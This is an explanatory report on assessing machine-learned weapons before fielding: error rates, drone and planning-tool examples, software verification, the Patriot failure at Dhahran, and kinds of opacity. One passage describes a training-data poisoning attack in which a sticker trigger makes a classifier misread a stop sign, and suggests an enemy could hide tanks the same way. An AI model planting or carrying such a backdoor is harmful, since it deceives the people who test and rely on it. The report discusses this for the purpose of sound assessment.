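# Transparency and Pre-Deployment Capability Assessment of Machine-Learned Weapons Systems

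## What is a machine-learned weapon, and what is assessed before it is fielded?

A machine-learned weapon is a weapons system that needs a learned model to find, choose or engage targets, or to manoeuvre into position to do so. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer adjusted during training on data, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Such models now recognise vehicles in images from drones, steer drones and ground robots, and propose plans of attack to staff officers. Armed forces have fielded weapons with some autonomy for decades, but most of the older ones followed rules that programmers wrote and could read. Developers find out what a learned model will do mostly by trying it after training, so any judgement of its abilities before fielding rests largely on trials.

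### How a model learns its task

A hypothetical small drone carries a camera and an image classifier, a learned model that sorts pictures into categories. Its task is to tell armoured vehicles from civilian trucks.

To build the classifier, engineers collect thousands of pictures taken from the air, and people label each one "armoured vehicle" or "truck". To a computer, a picture is a grid of brightness values. The model multiplies and adds these values in a long chain of steps, and the numbers it multiplies them by are its weights. The last step yields a score between 0 and 1, which the engineers read as the model's confidence that the picture shows an armoured vehicle. If the weights start out random, the first scores are worthless. The training program compares each score with the label, computes the size of the error, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value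 would have made that error smaller. Then it moves each weight a little in the better direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

After many passes over the pictures, the scores mostly match the labels. A small classifier has millions of weights, and no one has programmed in a description of a tank.

Engineers usually start from an already trained model rather than from random weights. Ukraine, for example, trained publicly available models on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence is set to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train targeting models.

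A model with millions of weights can fit its training pictures by, in effect, memorising them. Engineers therefore set some labelled pictures aside before training and use them only for testing. The model's score on these held-out test data estimates how well it will do on new pictures of the same kind, so if all the pictures were taken in summer, a good score doesn't show that the model will work in snow.

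### Two errors

The classifier can err by missing an armoured vehicle or by mistaking a civilian truck for one, which is a false engagement. The engineers choose the score above which the drone treats a vehicle as a target. Raising this threshold reduces false engagements but increases the number of missed vehicles.

A single accuracy figure can hide how many of the vehicles marked for attack are civilian. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for armoured vehicles, and the drone patrols a road where 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are armoured and the rest are civilian trucks. It will mark 19 of the 20 armoured vehicles and about 20 of the 980 trucks. Its accuracy is about 98%, but roughly half of the vehicles it marks for attack are civilian. An assessor therefore needs both error rates and an estimate of the share of vehicles that are armoured.

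Recognition systems make mistakes that few people would predict. In CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, an interviewee warned that trees can confuse the algorithms and that puddles with a metallic glint are sometimes misidentified as vehicles, so operators have to double-check target locks.

### Three jobs for learned models

The Russian V2U drone is a current example of a weapon that recognises targets, like the one in the imaginary case. Ukrainian specialists who took intercepted V2Us apart found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone, but enough computing power on board to run recognition and decision software. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded from this and from the drones' behaviour in the field that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system, one that selects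 its own targets, and continues to deploy it despite civilian casualties. The hardware is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but much weaker evidence of what the developers trained them to attack or how often they attack the wrong thing.

The V2U still looks like an exception. AI on Ukrainian drones typically does not handle the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

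Machine learning often handles steering. A pilot flies a first-person-view drone using video from its camera, and jamming or terrain can cut the link just before impact. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that a drone with machine vision stores an image of the target and stays locked onto it even if the target moves. The most widely used Ukrainian module, VGI-9, can follow targets moving at up to 80 km/h. This type of guidance raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which cites CSIS interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Much of the gain comes from no longer needing a stable radio link or a highly skilled pilot. The hit rate measures how often drones reach whatever they locked onto, not how often that object was the right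 target. Machine-learned steering is also spreading to ground vehicles. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's 429th Achilles Brigade and the company TENCORE recently tried an AI navigation system for ground robots on a combat mission.

The third job is proposing plans of attack. In September 2025 the US Air Force held DASH 3, a two-week experiment in which six industry teams and one Air Force team built planning tools and tested them with American, Canadian and British operators. A plan might set out several routes for a bomber, each with its own refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reported that the tools took under a minute and that 97% of the plans from the best ones were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their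 plans met both criteria.

That gap is large, but it is between the best tools and typical human performance. It also comes from a simulation that could not fully represent weather, so staff had to announce airfield closures and delays by hand. In an earlier round, DASH 2, which dealt with matching weapons to targets, the software was only about as accurate as people. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that one adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If one adjustment can change a result that much, the result applies only to the version tested, and a new version needs its own test. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports a further round in September 2026.

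Related software is already in wartime use. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets during the 2026 American campaign against Iran, in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. A Pentagon official said at a conference that more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

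### What separates these from older autonomous weapons

Autonomy is a poor guide to whether a weapon contains a learned model. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed to characterise lethal autonomous weapons as systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines this wording phrase by phrase. The wording does not mention learning, so it could cover a munition from the 1980s as well as a V2U. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, also applies to both.

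*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) defines a machine-learned weapon as a system that meets two criteria. First, the system needs machine learning to function, and this brings risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in surroundings unlike the training data. Second, at least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes, with some degree of autonomy, to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force. A system that meets both criteria still counts if humans oversee it.

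The Israeli Harpy, from the late 1980s, meets only the second half of the second criterion. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. It finds and destroys radars whose exact positions nobody knew before launch, and it can return to base if it finds none. Despite this considerable autonomy, Simmons-Edler and colleagues class it with older weapons that behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. An engineer can write a rule for recognizing a radar's signal, but the weapon can still cause unintended harm because that rule takes no account of people near the radar. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, add the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s and which can both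 detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human.

Developers turned to machine learning as the targets of loitering munitions changed. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes how these weapons have moved on from radars to armoured vehicles and even individual people. The Russian Lancet carries a commercial Nvidia computing module to track its targets. An armoured vehicle with its engine off and a net over it may emit no signal that an engineer could write a simple rule to detect, so developers have to rely on its appearance, which they train a model to recognise.

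The criteria exclude a robot that uses a learned model only to carry food to a trench, because it plays no part in the use of force, even though it meets the first criterion. They include planning tools, because giving advice is enough to meet the second criterion. Horowitz and Kahn, however, hold that decision-support systems "are not weapon systems", because people decide what to do with the recommendations. The distinction may matter a good deal for legal purposes, but it matters less to an assessor, since a bad recommendation can still lead to a strike on the wrong target. Because a person accepts or rejects the tool's advice, the assessor has to test the two together.

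### The vocabulary of testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification allows the classifier to miss 5% of armoured vehicles in daylight, testers show it daylight pictures of them and count how many it misses. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A fully verified classifier may still be useless to a brigade that fights mostly at dusk against vehicles under camouflage nets.

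Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and measure technical performance. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit to field. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force has traditionally run the two in sequence. A system that fails the developmental test goes back to the engineers, while one that passes moves on to the operational test and is cleared for fielding if it passes that too. Verification happens mostly during developmental testing and validation mostly during operational testing.

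With a learned model, all of this is after-the-fact testing, meaning that people find out what the model can do by trying it after training. They may do this before fielding, after fielding or both. An engineer who designs a shell can calculate its range before anyone fires it, and the firing trial then checks the calculation. No comparable calculation exists for how many trucks the drone's classifier will mistake for armoured vehicles, so that figure has to come from a trial.

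### Two kinds of claim

After testing, the testers might report that the classifier does its task reliably, finding at least 95% of armoured vehicles and mistaking at most 2% of trucks for them within a stated operating envelope. The envelope is the range of places, weather, targets, opponents and uses that the claim covers. Or they might report what the drone will not do, for example that it will not attack an ambulance, a combine harvester or a puddle.

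Trials are a good way to test the claim that the classifier is reliable. Testers can sample situations from within the envelope and see whether the classifier is right in each one. They can use statistics to work out how many trials they need.

The claim of absence is harder to support because no one can list everything that "something else" might include. Once testers have thought of ambulances and harvesters, they can photograph them and measure an error rate, which makes this another question about reliability. But they cannot plan tests for things they have not thought of, and probably no one had included puddles in a test plan before the first drone locked onto one. A single bad case refutes a claim of absence, while a long run of good cases supports it only for situations like the ones tested. An enemy also has good reason to look for situations that were not tested. The National Academies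 committee called it "a certainty" that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. If that is right, a claim of absence with no stated limits is probably false.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work on DASH 3, said that the team had observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs, during the experiment. That result covers two weeks of simulated combat and does not establish that the tools are free of hallucinations, and he did not claim that it did. According to Henley, Ohlund said that the team remained vigilant, particularly about language models without training in military jargon.

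Designers can make some claims of absence easier to check by enforcing a limit in ordinary code instead of relying on the learned model. For example, a few lines of code can block the drone from attacking outside a boundary on a map, and a programmer can read and check them. The drone must still determine its location, but that is a more familiar engineering problem. This approach does not work for ambulances, because the drone needs a learned model to recognise them.

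## Why is a learned model harder to inspect than ordinary software?

The drone uses a few lines of ordinary code to block attacks outside a boundary on a map, and a learned model to classify vehicles as armoured or not. Engineers have decades of practice in checking code like the boundary rule. Most of their methods don't work on the learned model, because those methods depend on someone having written down what each part of the program is for.

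### How engineers check ordinary code

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains in detail how developers met DO-178B, then the main standard for software on American civil aircraft. NASA's software handbook lists standards for cars, nuclear plants and spacecraft that require similarly thorough tests of the most critical code.

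The work starts with written requirements, each specific enough for a tester to check. One might read: "The drone shall attack only if it is inside the boundary and an operator has armed it." Engineers break broad requirements down into narrower ones until a programmer can turn each into code, and they record which lines carry out which requirement. They call this traceability. Here the code could be a single line:

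if inside_boundary and armed then allow_attack

A reviewer compares the line with the requirement and has a good chance of noticing if the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". Testers then write tests from the requirements rather than the code, because people who start from the code tend to accept whatever it does as correct.

Finally, testers measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. The weakest measure requires only that every statement run at least once. A single test with an armed drone inside the boundary achieves that, and the drone would pass even with the mistaken "or". Branch coverage, which Hayhurst and colleagues call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false. Testers could achieve it by adding an unarmed drone outside the boundary, but they would still miss the mistake. For the strictest measure that the standard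 requires, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. They therefore have to try an armed drone outside the boundary and an unarmed one inside it, and either test exposes the "or".

MC/DC is a compromise that can take as few as 37 tests for a decision with 36 conditions. Testing every combination of those conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

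Coverage also helps engineers find things the program should not do. Suppose a programmer left in a practice mode that ignores the boundary. It isn't in the requirements, so no test triggers it, but the coverage results will show lines that never ran. An engineer can read those lines, work out what they do and delete them. This provides some evidence that the program has no unwanted behavior, while testing alone provides little.

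### Where each step fails for the classifier

"Recognise armoured vehicles" is a reasonable broad requirement, but nobody can break it down completely into narrower ones. An engineer might try "has tracks and a turret", but that leaves out wheeled armoured carriers and could include some excavators. A tank under a net may show neither feature. Engineers have a set of labelled pictures instead of a specification, and the pictures do not settle the cases that nobody photographed. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) contrasts target-detection networks with route-planning algorithms, which engineers can prove correct without much difficulty because they can define the shortest route exactly.

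Without narrow requirements, engineers have nothing to trace the weights to. They can check the ordinary code that computes the classifier's score on the drone in the usual way, but that code only does arithmetic and could also run a model that sorts apples from pears. The weights make the model a vehicle classifier. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that for learned systems the links between requirements and implementation "are broken".

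A reviewer also cannot check a learned model's weights line by line, because there is no requirement to compare each one with. If number 48,211 in the file of weights is 0.0317, for example, the reviewer cannot tell whether that value is right.

Testers can still show the classifier labelled pictures, but a wrong answer doesn't necessarily point to a defect that someone should fix, as it would in ordinary software, which has to pass every test. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) explains that testers accept a learned model if its overall performance is above a chosen threshold. If the specification allows the classifier to miss 5% of armoured vehicles, one missed tank doesn't show that anything is wrong.

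Measuring branch coverage reveals almost nothing about a network, because the computer carries out much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, even one unrelated to the network's task. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test can give 100% coverage.

Researchers have tried to design better measures, such as neuron coverage. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level for at least one test picture. In an experiment in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), two pictures of single digits were enough for 100% neuron coverage of a small network that reads handwritten digits, even though they can show at most two of the ten digits.

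*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares finer measures, including a version of MC/DC. The evidence that such measures help find faults is weak. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested seven measures on six combinations of model and dataset and concluded that they were not good indicators of fault detection. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment with an MC/DC-style measure and 200 sets of 1,000 test pictures. Sets with more adversarial pictures, altered to fool the network, tended to score lower on coverage (correlation −0.54). The experiment used only one network and one attack method, but the five simpler measures in the same study did not track the share of adversarial pictures well either.

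Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, got better results by measuring how the outputs of a whole layer of neurons are distributed. Their score tracks the diversity of the test pictures, and pictures chosen using it exposed more varied errors. The score can usefully guide testers, but it can't replace coverage of ordinary code, where an engineer can read a line that no test has run and see what it does. A low score for a network suggests that the pictures are too alike, but it doesn't show which pictures are missing.

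Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe another option, which is to ignore the network and check whether the data include all combinations of certain features, such as tanks in snow at dusk. This check covers only the features that someone has thought to list.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery had failed to track it. The official inquiry, GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), found that the battery failed because its computer lost precision when converting time.

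After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and searched only that area, known as the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time between radar readings. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, like one third in decimal, so the computer had to cut it off to fit its 24-bit registers. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that this made every time too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours:

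100 hours = 100 × 60 × 60 = 360,000 seconds

360,000 ÷ 2^20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

The GAO calculated how far this error shifted the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. The GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres, still far too large for the Patriot to track its target. The Patriot lost its target once the range gate had shifted by 50%, after about 20 hours.

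Skeel attributes the failure to an incomplete software update combined with the rounding error. Programmers had added a more accurate time-conversion routine to help the Patriot deal with fast missiles. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second. If both times had been too small by one part in a million, their difference would have been too small by the same proportion, which is harmless.

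Engineers could find this cause because they could read every step of the software. The GAO's investigators reviewed the tracking programs, examined the machine instructions that caused the error, and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours, and it released corrected software five days later. The new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

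The danger could be calculated because the code was readable, although this did not save the soldiers. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20% shift after 8 hours means a 50% shift after 20 hours. The Army did not make this calculation. On 21 February it warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

### The same search in a classifier

Suppose a brigade reports that its drones keep locking onto crane trucks. Testers confirm that the classifier mistakes 2% of all civilian trucks for armoured vehicles, but 40% of crane trucks. Engineers find nothing wrong with the code, since the computer is doing the arithmetic correctly. They can compute how much a small change in each weight would alter a misclassified crane truck's score. That gives them millions of mostly tiny effects, and changing any of these weights could also alter the scores of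 tanks and other trucks.

The training data are a better place to look. They may contain few crane trucks, or some may be labelled wrongly. A crane may look like a gun barrel from above, or most of the tanks may have stood on muddy ground, where crane trucks also work. Engineers can test these guesses by painting out the crane, or by pasting the truck onto a clean road, and seeing whether the score falls. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that European guidance calls for developers to document every step from raw data to finished model, so that engineers and auditors can trace the causes of anomalies. Even so, the search may end with several plausible causes that each explain part of the error, rather than one faulty instruction.

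The engineers might then add 500 pictures of crane trucks and train the model again, which would change most of its weights. Like any new version, the retrained model would need testing, including all the old tests in case other mistakes had appeared. The GAO could calculate whether the Patriot correction worked over long running times, but no such calculation could show that the retrained classifier will recognise crane trucks in snow.

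### What causes the difficulty

Size makes inspection harder, but it isn't the main obstacle. The FAA's example of a network that engineers cannot trace to requirements has only thousands of weights. A small network is easier to assess when its task is exactly defined. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins Aerospace replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing with a compact network that recommended cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. The function was deliberately low-risk, with a pilot making the decision. Engineers could also, in principle, compare the network's answers with the older algorithm's, whereas no algorithm supplies the right answers for the drone's pictures.

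Even a small classifier would be hard to read, because it spreads what it has learned over many weights. The Patriot's program used the stored value of 0.1 only to convert the clock count into seconds. In the classifier, a single weight may help to detect gun barrels, shadows and tree trunks, and detecting gun barrels depends on thousands of weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these combinations of weights do, so far with partial success.

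A model's behaviour also depends on data that the model's file does not contain. The 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage that Enabled Intelligence plans to use would take one person about 171 years to watch at eight hours a day, every day. Engineers who start from someone else's trained model may never see the data behind it. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues) describes an attack in which doctored training data caused a classifier to misread a stop sign if it had a certain sticker on it. An enemy could try the same method to make the drone overlook tanks with a particular marking, and tests without that marking would not reveal the flaw.

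Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the pictures, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights and different mistakes. After training, a fixed classifier normally gives the same picture the same score every time. The randomness therefore mostly affects engineers who want to apply what they learned about one version to the next.

The model on the drone may also differ from the one in the laboratory. Developers often round off a model's weights so that it can run on a small computer, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that this can change its outputs. The Patriot's trouble began with one rounded number, whereas developers deliberately round millions of numbers in a learned model and rely on tests to find out the effect.

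Supplier secrecy is a different obstacle because a contract could remove it. Smith and colleagues found that assessors often cannot see a model's internals or training data, and that many design decisions are hard to work out from the finished system. They want assessors to inspect the data, review the source code and, ideally, retrain the model themselves. A supplier of ordinary software can also withhold its code, but an assessor who gets the code has most of what they need. For a learned model, the assessor also needs the data, the labels and the training records.

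Buyers may not know to ask for these. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI program and a conventional one through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main software acquisition process. They found that its guidance was weak or missing on training data governance, model traceability and when to retrain models. Other documents fill some of the gaps, but program offices have to find and interpret them. Stronger data rights would help testers a good deal, but even if a supplier handed over everything, no one could read the model's millions of weights.

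### Nobody can read a large ordinary program either

One objection is that this comparison makes ordinary software seem easier to inspect than it is. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) reports that the Patriot's weapons control program had more than a million lines of code. No one person could have kept all of it in mind, and the FAA's roadmap makes the same point about the design of modern aircraft. People can also miss errors when they read code. A reader could have found that a routine was missing from the Patriot's code, but the Army only noticed a problem when Israeli users sent data. Hayhurst and colleagues themselves warn that requirements can be incomplete and that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about software without testing every possible input, which is rarely practical.

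Engineers can inspect a large program by dividing it among many readers. One team checks the clock and another checks the radar, each with a written statement of what its part should do and what it should pass on to the others. An engineer who suspects an error in the time conversion can search for every place that uses it. Adding readers helps, and the FAA suggests that a language model may one day review all the material on an aircraft. Splitting a classifier's weights among a hundred engineers would achieve very little, because none of them would have a statement of what their share should do. Inspecting ordinary software still offers no guarantee, and old code with poor documentation can be nearly as obscure as a network.

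Aviation regulators already act on this difference. They approve large conventional programs for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The planned limits on learned systems depend on how much harm a failure could do, regardless of model size. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first joint American and European standard for these systems, planned for mid-2026, covers only less critical functions, and that its drafters have not agreed on initial guidance for the two most critical levels.

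*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes work on an alternative, for the most critical level, to tracing each weight to a requirement. Its example is a hypothetical system that keeps a landing aircraft on the runway's centre line. Developers would make a structured argument that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system carries it out, and that anything else it does is harmless. In its roadmap, the FAA calls proving harmlessness the largest challenge for AI. For ordinary code, engineers can support that part of the argument by reading the lines their tests never ran.

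## How does opacity of structure differ from opacity of behaviour?

A system is opaque in structure if people cannot work out from its internal parts how it produces its outputs. It is opaque in behaviour if people cannot reliably predict what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it. The drone's classifier is opaque in structure because nobody can work out from its weights how it classifies what it detects. That makes its behaviour harder to predict, but not necessarily unpredictable, since people can predict some machines without understanding how they work inside. People also fail to predict some machines even when they know every rule those machines follow.

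### Four combinations

A simple pressure mine is transparent in both structure and behaviour, because enough weight on top sets off the charge. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a report from the American non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, explains that testers understand this trigger well enough to infer how the mine will perform in untested conditions. They can also infer that it will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, so a predictable weapon isn't necessarily safe.

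Conway's Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, has plain rules but behaviour that is hard to foresee. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step the computer applies two rules to all the cells at once:

- A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours. Otherwise it stays dead.

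In Conway's Game of Life, four live cells in a square never change, and three in a row switch forever between a horizontal and a vertical line. But a pattern of five cells called the R-pentomino grows and scatters for 1,103 steps before it settles into pieces that stay still, repeat or glide away. Nobody could work out that number from the rules alone, so people found it by running the program. Mathematicians have also proved that no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Creel makes the general point in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that people cannot predict the results of some computations without completing them, and cannot predict others at all.

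A swarm of drones could pose a similar problem. Each drone might follow a few readable rules about spacing and pursuit, while the movement of the whole swarm depends on hundreds of drones reacting to one another. Porter and colleagues recommend testing interacting systems together, both live and in simulation, to look for unexpected behaviour of this kind. A computer can run the Game of Life exactly in advance because nothing outside the grid affects it, but no simulation can reproduce a battle exactly in advance.

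Suppose an army mounts the drone's classifier above the gate of its own depot. The camera never moves, floodlights keep the light steady, and the same few types of vehicle pass every day. After 10,000 vehicles, the guards have logged 12 mistakes. The weights are as unreadable as before, but the guards can expect about one mistake in the next 1,000 vehicles, as long as nothing at the gate changes.

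Some real networks also perform well at narrow tasks although nobody can interpret their internal structure. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, which can predict the shapes of proteins with atomic accuracy even when no similar structure is known. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) discusses the AI pilots in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in close-range air combat, which outperformed humans in several areas. Wood thinks the AI pilots' opacity matters little because targeting mistakes are much less likely in a dogfight between jets. That is a reason to expect few wrong targets, but nobody can predict from it how the AI pilots would manoeuvre in an unfamiliar situation.

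Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that is opaque in both structure and behaviour. It is trained on roads where the edge usually coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car may learn to detect the rise instead of the edge, and it will pass every test on such roads. Beside a cliff it detects no rise and drives off. The engineers could not see this rule in the weights, and the tests gave them no reason to suspect it.

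| | People can predict its behaviour | People cannot predict its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read its structure** | Pressure mine | Game of Life |
| **People cannot read its structure** | Classifier at the depot gate | Car trained on roads with raised edges |

When the army takes the classifier down from the gate and flies it over unfamiliar terrain, the classifier moves from the left column to the right, even though its weights have not changed. Opacity of behaviour therefore depends on the operating envelope as well as on the model.

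Both kinds of opacity also depend on who is examining the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that nobody could understand even in principle from systems that are opaque only in practice, because a particular user lacks the training or the model has too many parts to examine.

### Other ways of dividing opacity

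Creel divides transparency into three forms, all of which concern how a system produces its outputs. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, the general rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data. For example, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in high-altitude balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could find that error by reading the code. The Patriot failure at Dhahran also depended partly on the particular run, since the clock error grew the longer the missile battery had been on.

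A system can be structurally transparent in Creel's sense and still have an opaque structure. Someone who has a small network's weights and a new picture can trace every neuron's response and work out the network's answer by hand. In that sense they know how the code works, but they still don't know why the network classifies pictures as it does, so Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency. Tracing doesn't help much with forecasting either, because it requires the picture, and nobody has the pictures that the drone will take tomorrow. Even all of Creel's forms of transparency together would not guarantee a forecast. For example, a programmer can understand the Game of Life's rules, its code and the computer it runs on without knowing what a new pattern will do.

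Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, separates opacity of inference from opacity of training. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from the training data. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque but not training-opaque. For example, anyone can follow a decision tree (a flowchart of questions learned from data) that asks only about colour and shape, but nobody could keep track of one with a million nested questions. Working out how any single number in the larger tree came from the data would still be fairly easy.

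Opacity of inference is close to opacity of structure. Opacity of training concerns a model's history, so it matches neither opacity of structure nor opacity of behaviour. It matters most to engineers who want to know how retraining will change the model.

The closest match to the distinction between opacity of structure and opacity of behaviour is in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The study treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. A system should do what people expect (predictability), and for reasons they can grasp (understandability). *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, describes significant ambiguity about what both terms mean.

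Part of the ambiguity is in the word "expect", which can mean "require" or "predict". Opacity of behaviour concerns only prediction. A commander might require a weapon to spare farmers but predict that a mine will kill them.

Predictability can also depend on the surroundings. Wood discusses Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable, its operators cannot say exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find inside. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers on such a mission, and that the better question is whether people can predict what the drone will do in response to a particular input. Its behaviour is opaque when they cannot. If the operators know how the drone responds to a dead end, a flood or a person, its behaviour is not opaque to them, even though they don't know which it will meet.

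Policy debates often merge these ideas. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a report on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency. A government that promises a "transparent" weapon might therefore mean that its engineers can explain how the weapon decides, or only that they have tested it thoroughly.

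### Is a good record enough?

Durán argues that people can be justified in relying on an algorithm without seeing how it works. Under this view, called computational reliabilism, a person may believe an output if it came from a reliable system, one whose outputs are true most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm and includes performance measures, formal methods, the competence of the experts who built and maintain the system, and the standards of their research field.

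Durán does not think a high score is enough to show that a network is reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is no better than chance. To check that the network had not just memorised the pictures, Wu and Zhang trained it again with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still considers the network unreliable. Developers can achieve high accuracy by choosing the data carefully and adjusting the settings, and a high score doesn't show that a face reveals criminality.

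A vehicle classifier could have a similar fault. If analysts labelled every vehicle in a military column as armoured, the classifier could score well by recognising columns, and it might then mark a convoy of aid trucks for attack. Testers who used the same labels would miss the fault. The record Durán has in mind would have to cover how the analysts labelled the vehicles, which requires access to the developers' work but not the ability to read the weights.

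Simmons-Edler and colleagues also put performance first, for more practical reasons. They want international standards for validating machine-learned weapons, and they argue that real-world performance "should take precedence over interpretability" because interpretability is still poorly standardised for complex models. Their standards would include benchmarks for behaviour and minimum performance when the context changes, but would let developers choose the design. They still list opacity of structure among the risks of these weapons, partly because it makes failures harder to detect.

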